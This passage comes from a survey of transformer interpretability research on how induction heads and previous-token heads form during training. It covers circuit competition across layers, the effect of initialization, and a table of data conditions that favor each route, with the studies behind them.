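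This could explain why a large $\beta_{23}$ helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2, which doesn't contain it. A large $\beta_{23}$ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so the one in layers 1 and 2 can win. The boundaries between outcomes fit this account. As the starting values changed, the result switched sharply between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the others, but gradually between the two circuits that share layer 1. The training curves also appear to fit the explanation, though the researchers do not prove it.

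In all three circuits, some head attends to the previous token, so the task requires such a head and initialization affects where it forms. Each layer has only one head, so it has to perform one function or the other. A layer with several heads could perform both, which would probably weaken the competition.

Another experiment tested how much of a two-layer model takes part in the competition. After every training step, the researchers removed all components of the weights except the three that form the induction circuit and the one that memorizes familiar pairs. The model still learned much as the full network did. The researchers compare the induction circuit to a winning ticket in the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains a small part that could learn the task alone. The three-layer results show why such a part is hard to identify from the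 size of its starting weights.

### Conditions that favor each route

In the table, matching means attending to a token because the token before it equals the current one.

| Condition | Route it favors | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One position is much more informative than the others | That position, which is the previous token only if lag 1 is the most useful | Yüksel and colleagues: proof and trained one-layer models |
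| The informative token occurs several times in a sequence | Faster concentration on that token | Zucchet and colleagues: calculation and simulations |
| Token frequencies are useful on their own | A longer period without a previous-token head or matching | Edelman and colleagues: trained two-layer models |
| Repeats occur at one or a few distances | Links between particular positions | Kawata and colleagues: proof with the preceding token supplied, and trained models |
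| Repeats occur at many distances | Matching | Kawata and colleagues: the same proof and experiments |
| Repeated pairs are frequent and reliable | Matching | *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*: small language models, with induction scores only |
| Training repeats the samples with most influence on a head | Faster growth of attention to the previous token, or of matching | *Mechanistic Data Attribution*: retrained Pythia models |
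| Most pairs are familiar and have few exceptions | Prediction from the current token, without attention | *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*: proof and a trained two-layer model |
| Some matching weights start large | The same two routes, but in different layers | *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*: trained three-layer models |
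| Each position has its own vector | Separate links for each position, weaker late in the sequence | Bietti and colleagues: proof and trained models |
| Position vectors encode relative distance | One lag throughout the sequence | Wang and Sato: proof and trained models |
| Training of a large model continues for longer | The first token, as an attention sink, in many later heads | Xu: checkpoints of three language models |
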